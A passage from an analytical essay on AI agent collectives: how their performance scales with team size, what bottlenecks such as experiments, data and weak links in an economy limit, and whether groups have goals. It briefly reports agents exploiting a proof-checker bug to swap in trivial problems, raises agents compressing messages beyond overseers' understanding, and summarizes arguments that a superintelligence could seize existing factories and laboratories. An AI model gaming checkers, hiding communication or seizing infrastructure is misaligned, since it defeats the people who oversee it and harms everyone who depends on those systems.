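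All this is compatible with Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, as Go shows. In 2016, six years after the date of Arbital's example, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The people at DeepMind who built it could not have played at that level, alone or by voting. They divided up a research project, which groups are good at, and built a machine that could. So a collective with limited insight can sometimes get around the limit, but this may take decades, and it also involves steps that must be done in sequence.

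Ngo argues in *AGIs as collectives* that one person whose brain had doubled in size would far outthink a pair of ordinary people who pooled their efforts. Evolution or training shapes the parts of a single brain to work together, and those parts exchange far more information than two people can put into words. Arbital likewise lists solving problems that require "one BIG brain" among the advantages an AI might have over a firm. Nobody has tested this on humans, but AI developers make a similar comparison whenever they choose between one large system and several small ones.

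*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares *scaling up*, which gives a fixed budget of computing power to one agent, with *scaling out*, which divides it among many. Suppose the agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each agent's edge over guessing is small and grows as *x*<sup>β</sup> with the computing power *x* it uses. Splitting the budget among *n* agents reduces each agent's edge by a factor of *n*<sup>β</sup>, but if their errors are independent, pooling the votes strengthens the signal relative to the noise by √*n*. Together, these effects multiply the signal relative to the noise by *n*<sup>½ − β</sup>. More agents are better when β is below one half, meaning that extra computing power does little for a single agent, and one stronger agent is better when β is above one half. Shared errors strengthen the case for the single agent.

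### How AI groups could differ from human ones

Much of the work in a large human organization is keeping people informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand form 499,500. Organizations deal with this through hierarchies. If each manager can supervise seven people, an organization of a million needs eight levels below the top, and information may get lost at each level.

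Genewein and colleagues expect groups of AGIs to need far fewer levels of management, because AI systems can exchange information at very high bandwidth. An AGI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. If each AGI could supervise a thousand agents directly, an organization of a million would need only two levels below the top. That would allow more centralized planning than human organizations can manage. But an executive that spent one second on each of a million reports would need about eleven and a half days to read them. It could read faster or copy itself to share the reading, though the copies would then have to agree on what they had read.

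Genewein and colleagues also describe decentralized alternatives, such as an economy of agents, for which they cite work by Qi and by Tomašev. In such an economy, auctions and prices would direct effort without a central planner, much as they do in human markets. They expect the winning form to depend on the situation.

Besides sharing memories, a group of AIs could rewrite the rules it works by whenever it found better ones. Ngo observes that how well a group thinks depends partly on these rules; a well-designed debate, for example, makes it easier to tell which side is right. Human groups can change their rules too, but a firm that restructures has to retrain people and overcome the objections of those who liked the old structure.

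High bandwidth between agents makes it harder for the humans in charge to follow what the agents are telling one another. Ngo suggests slowing their communication down to make the group easier to understand. In the comments on Ngo's essay, one reader objected that agents under a tight limit might compress their messages until they looked like random noise.

Current AI groups have few of these advantages. Their agents mostly communicate in ordinary text and have to condense what they know into short messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call the resulting loss a "coordination tax". A single agent avoids this loss because everything it has seen is in one working memory. Genewein and colleagues add that specialization in today's AI groups is often superficial, with the same model given different instructions. Human groups gain a lot from members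 who know different things, and it is still unclear how far groups made of copies of one model can gain in the same way.

AI systems have begun to organize their own teams, though. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management and writes about AI, had expected people to design these teams as carefully as they build companies. In October 2026, he said he had been wrong. He wrote in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that organizing work "is just one more thing AI can learn to do". This is one observer's experience, and it doesn't show how good the resulting organizations are.

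### Measured performance of small AI teams

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law using teams of one to five agents that all ran the same model. Each team had to complete 20 small programming tasks, such as parts of a mathematics library. In the most parallel version, 18 of the tasks were independent. In a mixed version, ten formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. The researchers assigned the tasks in advance so the agents didn't have to negotiate over them.

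As the law predicts, the teams gained most on parallel jobs, less on mixed ones and almost nothing on serial ones. Even on parallel jobs, however, the typical speed-up was 2.19-fold, significantly below the law's limit of 3.6-fold for five agents. Teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below the limit. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let agents choose their own tasks, the agents also made conflicting changes, spent effort on messages and waited for slower teammates, all of which are familiar problems in computer networks.

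Kim and colleagues studied the quality of results rather than speed. They compared single agents with four designs of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. In an *independent* team, agents work alone and one of them just joins the results together. In a *centralized* team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks it. In a *decentralized* team, all the agents talk to each other. A *hybrid* team is centralized but also allows some direct talk between agents. Each team had the same total budget of steps as the single agent, so each member had fewer steps.

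| Type of task | Worst team compared with a single agent | Best team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | −70% | −39% |

The results differ so much because the tasks differ. In financial analysis, several agents can look at company filings, news and market data at the same time, and the centralized teams raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. In the *Minecraft* tasks, each step usually depends on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do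 the crafting. Only the crafting was necessary, and the other two jobs used up messages and steps that the team needed.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This could mean that teams will become less useful as models improve, or only that people will need to give them harder tasks, where there is more room to improve. Their statistical model identified the best design for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, but it explained little more than a third of the variation in scores, so it is a better guide to how to organize a team than to how well the team will do.

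In this study, independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the teams failed. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, to roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, and checking by a lead agent did help.

The equal budgets make this a test of organization, but somebody who can run a million instances does not have to divide one worker's budget among them. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a team could use more tokens than a single agent. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 split up a question and sent agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to search for different parts of the answer. On Anthropic's internal test, this team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary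 chat. In a separate test of web research, Anthropic found that the number of tokens explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of what looks like a benefit of teamwork may therefore come from doing more work, with the team as a convenient way to do it.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in teams of LLM agents and sorts them into poor instructions or system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Human organizations have trouble with all of these too. A better model may help with some of them, but even a very capable agent cannot use information that another agent never passed on.

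### What happens with larger teams

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that developed an application together. The title refers to a book by the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The average number of tokens used per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams, because agents spent more of their effort on coordination. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the application, so a team of fifty might still be worth having for someone who can pay for the tokens.

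Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had a swarm of AI agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software. Cursor then set out to engineer its swarms more deliberately instead of just adjusting them until they worked.

In an earlier attempt to create a whole society, *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera placed between 10 and more than 1,000 AI agents in *Minecraft*, where they could talk, trade and explore. Altera reported that agents took up specialized roles, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on cultural and religious ideas. The project also showed how a small misunderstanding can spread through a group. If one agent asks another for a pickaxe, the second may reply "Sure thing!" while the part that controls its actions sends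 it exploring. The first agent then tries to mine with a pickaxe it doesn't have. Altera added a central controller to each agent to keep its words and actions consistent.

*Project Sid* is better evidence that AI agents can reproduce the outward form of a society than that a society of agents can achieve more than its members could separately. In one of Altera's tests, a group of 49 agents collected around 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 different items in four hours, and then the total levelled off. But as in Altera's single-agent test, the agents started too far apart to interact. The total therefore measures what many agents can find separately, and doesn't measure what they might have gained from a division of labour.

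In *Swarm Scaling*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, tries to estimate how performance grows with the size of a swarm. Clark (2026) describes his results in *Import AI 475*. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each therefore used about half as many as the single agent, and because they worked at the same time, the team could in theory finish in half the time. Ord describes the general pattern with a parameter λ (lambda), which economists use for the tendency of researchers to get in one another's way. Running *N* times as many agents improves performance about as much as giving one agent *N*<sup>λ</sup> times as many tokens. For ten times as many agents, that is a factor of 3 to 5, which puts λ at roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

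Whether that is a lot depends on how far the pattern extends. If it held up to a million agents, using them would help as much as giving a single agent about 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens. That is an enormous gain, though far less than a millionfold. Ord had hoped for a lower λ because it would have made it less likely that AI systems could rapidly accelerate their own development.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out AI research, uses a different formula. It gives a score *P* out of 100 for *N* agents that work for time *t*:

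*P* = 100 × *g* ÷ (*g* + 1), where *g* = α × log(γ*t* + 1) × log(β*N* + 1)

The researchers fit α, β and γ to the data. Because the number of agents appears inside a logarithm, each tenfold increase eventually adds about the same amount to *g*. If β is 1 and a thousand agents score 50, a million agents working for the same time score only 67. The formula can help someone choose between more agents and more time. But it cannot show whether some problems are beyond any number of agents, because the researchers required from the start that the score approach perfect as agents are added.

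Ramez Naam, a futurist and writer, thinks that some probably are, at least for copies of today's models. He argues that more agents mostly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. In an earlier essay, Naam noted that OpenAI had used 124 times as many tokens per researcher but run only 1.6 times as many experiments. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because experiments also need chips and time, which extra tokens do not provide. Naam grants that experimental data is limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change his conclusion.

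Existing experiments are consistent with very different predictions about a million agents. Suppose we know only that four agents finish a job twice as fast as one. A power law like Ord's fits this if λ is 0.5, and it predicts that a million agents would be 1,000 times as fast as one. Amdahl's law also fits if the agents can split two-thirds of the job among themselves, but it predicts that a million would be only three times as fast. With ten agents the two predictions are still close, at 3.2-fold and 2.5-fold. With a hundred they are 10-fold and 2.9-fold, so a well-controlled test with just a hundred agents could rule out one of the predictions for a given kind of job.

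## What such a system could build

Even if the most optimistic of these predictions is right, and a million well-organized agents can out-think any group of humans, they would still lack most of what a civilization uses to make things, which also includes accumulated knowledge, tools, factories, energy, supply chains and institutions. A million engineers on an uninhabited island would know how a computer works, but they would have to grow food, find ore and build furnaces before they could make one.

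An AI system would start with much of what people know, and it could use a good deal of what they own.

### Knowledge, tools and factories

Written knowledge is the easiest part to inherit, because developers train their models on it. To show how much this knowledge matters, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but only on science from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested the fairer test of giving an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025, he thought no system could pass it.

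Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm, hunt or gather his own food, even with every earlier scientific text at hand. An AI system similarly depends on people to run the power stations, replace failed chips and stock the laboratory. The written record also has gaps, because technicians learn to handle delicate samples by practice and scientists rarely publish experiments that didn't work. An AI would have to ask these people, watch them or work out the missing knowledge for itself.

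Software tools are easy to copy. To make physical tools, an AI could rent laboratory space, order materials and pay a contract manufacturer, as a small biotechnology company does. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people. Such a system could also rely on banks, courts and delivery services, though for now a human or a company has to sign the contracts. But the owners of the resources it uses can refuse, raise their prices or cut off the power. An AI that had to manage without human cooperation would have to build its own robots, chip plants and power supply.

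### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five things that can keep the marginal return to intelligence low. He uses this term for how much more a little extra intelligence achieves if everything else stays the same.

A large scientific project may have a minimum length that no amount of thinking can reduce, because experiments take time and scientists often need the result of one before they can design the next. Bacteria and other cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and experiments on people can take years.

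A shortage of data can also limit what intelligence achieves. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Some systems are too complex to predict. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract one another by gravity. In chaotic systems like this, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days of useful prediction, no matter how clever the forecaster is.

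Laws, habits and governments also limit what such a system could build. Amodei thinks that nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators have achieved much less than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears.

The last limit is physics. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Unlike the other limits, the one that humans impose depends partly on the AI's motives. Amodei writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get its work done. An AI without such scruples could skip a clinical trial if nobody stopped it, but its cell cultures would grow no faster. People who say that society will slow AI down are therefore partly making an assumption about the AI's goals.

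Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, he argues, intelligence can work around all of them except the laws of physics. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build instruments that collect the missing data, or improve the system of clinical trials. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. One example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but they took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. They seem to have been missing an idea, which more or better thinkers might have found sooner. On this basis, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. But CRISPR is a success chosen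 in hindsight, so we can't infer from it how many similar ideas are waiting in the existing literature.

Intelligence may have an upper limit. The blog Noahpinion quotes a conjecture that intelligence is a conversion ratio with a best possible value, so improving it is like making a ball rounder, and after a while the ball is round enough. According to the conjecture, machines will still be faster and have more memory than people. If it is right, an AI's advantage would eventually come more from speed and numbers than from quality, and slow experiments would matter even more.

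### A ten-year drug programme

Waiting limits how much an AI can speed up a project. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and people spend four of those years thinking, planning and writing, and the other six waiting for experiments and trials. Even if an AI did all the thinking, planning and writing instantly, the drug would still take six years. This is the speed-up formula from the previous section, with waiting as the part that nobody can speed up.

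| Speed of thinking | Total time with six years of waiting | Total time with three years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 10 years | 7 years |
| 10 times as fast | 6.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 100 times as fast | 6.04 years | 3.04 years |
| Instant | 6 years | 3 years |

If six of the programme's ten years are waiting, faster thinking can speed it up by at most 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 times. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, and the next tenfold increase saves about four months. If better methods halve the waiting, the limit rises to 3.3 times. Halving the waiting shortens the programme by half for a very fast AI, but by less than a third for a team that thinks at human speed. A fast thinker therefore gains the most from better methods, and can also do the most thinking about how to find them.

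More effective drugs can shorten the waiting because their trials need fewer patients. The number needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that add a few months of life. The COVID-19 vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Choosing better candidates can also reduce the waiting. If one candidate in ten works, a team that tests them one at a time needs ten attempts on average. If better judgement raises that to one in five, the team needs five attempts and waits half as long in total, even though each experiment takes the same time as before.

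Amodei forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and often have to follow one another. Progress could be ten times faster even though each programme can finish at most 1.7 times sooner, because the rate of progress also depends on how many programmes run at once. A developer that runs ten times as many will produce ten times as many drugs, even if each still takes six years.

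This doesn't work for discoveries that depend on one another. At six years per step, a decade allows one complete step and part of a second. Amodei thinks that many of the important discoveries are independent, and that trials could delay each drug by only about a year. If thinking were almost instant, a one-year delay would make the invented programme ten times as fast. But that requires cutting the wait from six years to one, so the forecast relies heavily on better methods as well as fast thinking.

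### Using human infrastructure to build the next stage

Yudkowsky and Soares think that physical infrastructure would hold a superintelligence back much less than this. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI doesn't need to invent industrial machines when it can take control of those people have already built. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed anything from humans. They note that a handful of humans started naked on the savannah and ended up with a technological civilization, and that a superintelligence would be cleverer and start with modern industry.

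The savannah example shows that such growth is possible, but it took humans a very long time. How fast an AI could do it depends mostly on how long each stage takes. Suppose ten thousand robots build more robots until there are ten billion, a millionfold increase that requires about 20 doublings. This would take about 20 years if their number doubled every year, or 20 months if it doubled every month. Yudkowsky and Soares give no doubling time, and faster thinking alone does not determine it, because the robots also have to mine, smelt, ship and assemble. But a clever designer could choose materials and machines that double quickly, and bacteria show that physics allows some self-copying systems to double in less than an hour.

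Some readers of Amodei's essay made similar objections in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong. One wrote that Amodei seems to assume AIs will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years, when they could become far smarter and far more numerous. Amodei had written in a footnote that AI would probably help create more powerful AI, but that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit the effect. The commenter replied that AIs would apply many times more intellectual labour to these bottlenecks than our whole civilization has ever spent on any topic, and asked how anyone could be confident that the AIs would find no way around them.

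That is a fair question for anyone who treats a bottleneck as permanent. But even if we don't know that something is impossible, we may not know how to do it, and the discussion offers few details. The same commenter expected energy production to grow more than 10-billion-fold by 2035 if AIs beat top human experts in 2027 and whoever was in control went as fast as possible from then on. Energy production would have to double about every three months for eight years, and would end up at roughly a million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

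Another commenter suggested, more modestly, that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. That seems plausible for experiments that consist mostly of handling things. But if a technician works for one day and the cells then grow for nine, a robot that works ten times as fast shortens the experiment only from ten days to 9.1. Robots could still run hundreds of such experiments side by side and work through the night, which would increase the number of results more than it would shorten the wait for each one.

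A limit can be absolute and still matter little in practice. A commenter in the discussion estimated that a common Nvidia chip uses around 10 million times the minimum energy that physics requires, so chips could become far more efficient before reaching that limit. Genewein and colleagues observe that even an ASI could not play provably perfect chess, because there are far too many possible games, but very strong play needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power that perfect play would.

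### Weak links in an economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study bottlenecks in whole economies. The two Stanford economists treat output as the result of many different tasks, all of them essential. If *Y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the output of task *i*, total output is

*Y* = (Σ *Y*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(σ − 1) ÷ σ</sup>)<sup>σ ÷ (σ − 1)</sup>

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, as Jones and Tonetti assume, and every task but one is available in unlimited amounts, total output equals the output of the remaining task. They call a task that limits output in this way a *weak link*.

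If σ is one half, the formula becomes 1 ÷ *Y* = Σ (1 ÷ *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>), which works like Amdahl's law. If machines do five of ten equally important tasks in unlimited amounts, output only doubles. If they do nine, it rises tenfold. In an economy, however, workers from the automated tasks can move to the others. With five tasks automated, each remaining task would have twice as many workers, and output would rise fourfold. With nine automated, it would rise a hundredfold. The drug programme has no equivalent, since extra technicians do not make cells divide faster.

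Jones and Tonetti then look at how automation has affected growth so far. On individual tasks, the productivity of machines in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks rather than from using better machines for the same ones.

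Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth vary widely with the pace of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite in the model around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The historical part depends on a measurement they call "heroic", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year.

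Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and people who work in AI. Coey quotes figures from Jones and Tonetti's work that put output only 4% higher by 2040. But one can accept weak links and still expect very fast growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, and predicts at least 30%, mainly because automation may come earlier than Jones considers. The formula cannot settle this because it gives the effect of automating the last tasks, but not when they will be automated.

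An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), found that many arguments against explosive growth name a bottleneck, such as a physical limit, without working out how much growth it would still allow. This complaint is reasonable because, in the example with ten tasks, a single task that machines would never do would limit output, but the limit could be a hundred times today's output.

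Weak links also make it easier to do damage than to build. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may bring the risks of AI sooner while delaying its benefits, because breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. His example is someone who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the ten-task economy, making one task ten times as productive raises total output by 10%, while making it a tenth as productive cuts output by 47%. An AI system might therefore be able to cripple a modern economy many years before it could run one.

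### DeepMind's list of bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that might slow the development of AI itself between AGI and ASI, and they pair each with something that might counter it.

| Possible bottleneck | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, data that AI systems generate, more efficient learning |
| Money, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
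| Large neural networks turn out not to be enough | New methods, perhaps with help from existing AI |
| Research gets harder as a field matures | More and better artificial researchers |
| AI systems cannot form concepts that humans lack | Large groups of agents, learning directly from the world |
| Nobody can measure superhuman ability quickly and reliably | Tests that AI creates, AI help for human judges |
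| Accidents, public opposition or regulation slow development | Economic, political and military competition |

They do not say which of these will turn out to be serious. Their own figures suggest that AI could strongly counter the growing difficulty of research. By one estimate, keeping computer chips improving steadily takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A country needs years to train that many people, but an AI developer could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Genewein and colleagues note that this covers only the thinking, and that artificial researchers still have to run experiments.

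Experiments matter most for the bottleneck about concepts, called the "abstraction barrier". According to this hypothesis, today's models can recombine concepts that people have written down but may be unable to form truly new ones. To get past this barrier, a system would have to derive new concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world, where experiments run only as fast as chemical reactions and moving parts allow. Progress in AI would then be as slow as ordinary laboratory science.

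A fast automatic checker saves a lot of waiting, but if it is faulty it can quickly reward worthless work. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others quickly copied the trick, while some protested, tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott.

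### Mathematics and laboratory work

If waiting is what holds intelligence back, AI should advance fastest in fields that require the least waiting. Mathematics is one such field, because it needs no laboratory and a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language.

According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new model on August 28, 2026. By September 21, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On October 6, OpenAI released several hundred results, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson counted 372 of them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which is central to understanding which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The Navier–Stokes solution is credited to a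 large swarm, but Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so they apparently needed no organization.

In November, PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) described how the company's research system, which ran instances of an unreleased Anthropic model, settled a question open since 2008. The proof shows that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems.

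Later that month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, or 435,000 pages at 40 lines a page. A computer can check all of this, though it is too long for a person to read. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes both proofs, which came out on the same day and establish bounds of different strength.

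These results are strong evidence for Amodei's first step, that intelligence can bring very fast progress where nothing else is in short supply. They also depended on earlier human work. PSI credits ideas by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, and four Stanford researchers who read the proof wrote that it "draws on and extends several lines of work". The results therefore leave the question of the abstraction barrier open. Recombining human ideas can evidently achieve much more than many mathematicians expected, and nobody yet knows its limits.

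The slow step was now for people to understand the proofs. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of them so far. This matters little if other AI systems use the proofs, but a great deal if engineers or regulators must understand a result before acting on it. A theorem may also have no immediate practical use. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson points out that the proof doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers. It rules out a kind of speed-up that most experts had not believed in.

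Physical designs are harder to check than proofs, because a computer usually can't confirm that they work. For example, if an AI designed proteins to bind to a target molecule and one in ten did, people would have to test them in a laboratory to find out which ones.

Failures use up materials but add hardly any time if the laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 10% chance of success, a batch of 29 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one that worked, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> is about 0.05. In practice, some targets are harder than others, and designs from one model probably tend to fail together. A protein drug that binds its target must also be safe and effective in people, and clinical trials could take most of the years in the invented programme.

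The mathematical results do not test whether an AI could expand industry by itself, because doing mathematics does not require factories. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on robots that can staff a factory and build the next one, and Genewein and colleagues exclude forecasts of general robotics from their study. The 2026 results are therefore much stronger evidence for large gains from intelligence than for rapid growth in physical industry, though they do not rule out such growth.

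### Reach, access and time

A claim about what an AI system could build is incomplete unless it specifies what the system has access to and how much time it has. An AI not much better than today's may well be able to build a vaccine if it has a contract with a well-equipped laboratory, permission to run trials and two years. With only an internet connection and a month, even a system far more intelligent than any human may be unable to do so. To build a civilization's worth of industry, an AI would need access to resources such as mines and power stations, and it might need anywhere from months to decades.

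A claim that a system could make a vaccine is about what the system is able to do, so it needs to specify only the system's access and time. It would be equally true whether the system was eager to make the vaccine or would make it only if asked.

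## Whether firms, states and civilizations have goals

Someone who compares an AI system to a country may expect it to want what countries want, such as territory, security or prestige. That expectation is reasonable only if countries have goals and the AI shares whatever gives countries those goals. Not every human group has goals. The people on a busy street, for example, have hundreds of separate plans and no common one. A company, however, can adopt a plan that most of its staff dislike and stick to it for years.

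### When a group counts as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that an organized group can have beliefs and aims of its own and act on them. They call such a group a *group agent*. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that an agent has to meet, whether it is a person, a group or a machine:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
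- It has states that set out how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with its beliefs.

List goes to the kitchen because he believes there is tea there and wants to drink some. Similarly, an airline might lease two more aircraft because it forecasts that more people will fly to Lisbon next summer and aims to carry a third of them. None of the conditions for agency requires consciousness. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit count companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities as group agents.

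List argues for taking a statement like "Microsoft intends to increase profits" literally, rather than as shorthand for a statement about its managers, because social scientists cannot do without such statements. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and political scientists have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that if we need to ascribe goals to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has them, just as we have reason to believe in gravity.

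People can act together without forming a group agent. Workers on strike coordinate, for example, but each still decides individually. A group agent can have goals even when its members disagree bitterly about its direction, as long as we need those goals to explain what the group does as a whole.

### How a group can disagree with its members

A problem called the *discursive dilemma* shows why a group's beliefs can't always be those of most of its members. If they always were, there would be little reason to ascribe beliefs to the group as well. Suppose a company has three directors, who agree to build a factory only if demand for the product will last (P) and the factory will stay within budget (Q).

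| Director | P: demand will last | Q: the factory will stay within budget | P and Q: build the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each director's votes are consistent, but the board accepts both reasons for building the factory and then refuses to build it. If a shareholder asks why, the board cannot give a reason that is consistent with its votes.

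The board can avoid this by voting only on P and Q and then drawing the conclusion that follows. It will build the factory, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Or it can vote only on whether to build. It will then reject the factory but have no agreed reasons, and at the next meeting it may approve a warehouse on the assumption that demand will last. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) argues that any group with declared purposes will face this dilemma and has to enforce consistency on the group as a whole, not just on each member. A procedure that does this will sometimes commit the group to a view that most of its members reject.

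This need not be rare. If each of the three directors is equally likely to accept or reject each premise, and all these judgements are independent, the dilemma occurs in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9% of the time. In a very large group it would occur about 25% of the time, because both premises would win a majority about that often, while about three-quarters of the members would always reject at least one of them. Real directors discuss the evidence and influence one another, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

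The same example can be used against List and Pettit. Suppose the board votes only on the premises. Ben opposes the factory and can see that it will otherwise go ahead, so he votes against P even though he believes it. P now loses 2 to 1, and the board's official view is that demand will not last, although two of the three directors think it will. An investor who relied on this view might expect the company to cut production, and would probably be wrong. Explaining the vote requires knowing what Ben wants. Treating a group as an agent therefore works best when its members have little reason or opportunity to vote strategically.

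### Real goals or "as if" goals

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's organization chart and decision-making rules form an internal decision structure, which combines what individuals do and intend into a decision of the company. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, calls Velasquez's argument the strongest sustained objection to this view. Velasquez held that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. In his view, people have conscious minds in which their intentions literally exist, while a group has only "as if" intentions, either because it resembles a person or because somebody, such as a lawmaker, has declared that we should treat it like one.

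Lawyers have a similar disagreement. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) describes three theories, in which a corporation is just a group of people who agree to act as one, a fiction created by the state, or an entity with interests of its own. Courts have long decided cases without settling on any of them.

Who is correct may matter a great deal for questions of blame or rights. It matters less for prediction, because an "as if" goal that reliably guides what a company buys and sells is as useful to a forecaster as a real one. But the objection weakens the inference from groups to AI. If a corporation's goals exist only in the minds of its members, an AI system with no human members cannot have goals in the way a corporation does.

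### Applying the conditions

A large firm meets List's conditions fairly well. It keeps accounts, makes forecasts and sets targets, and its staff act on them. A very small firm is a less interesting case because, as Kuipers notes, its agency is effectively that of the people who created it.

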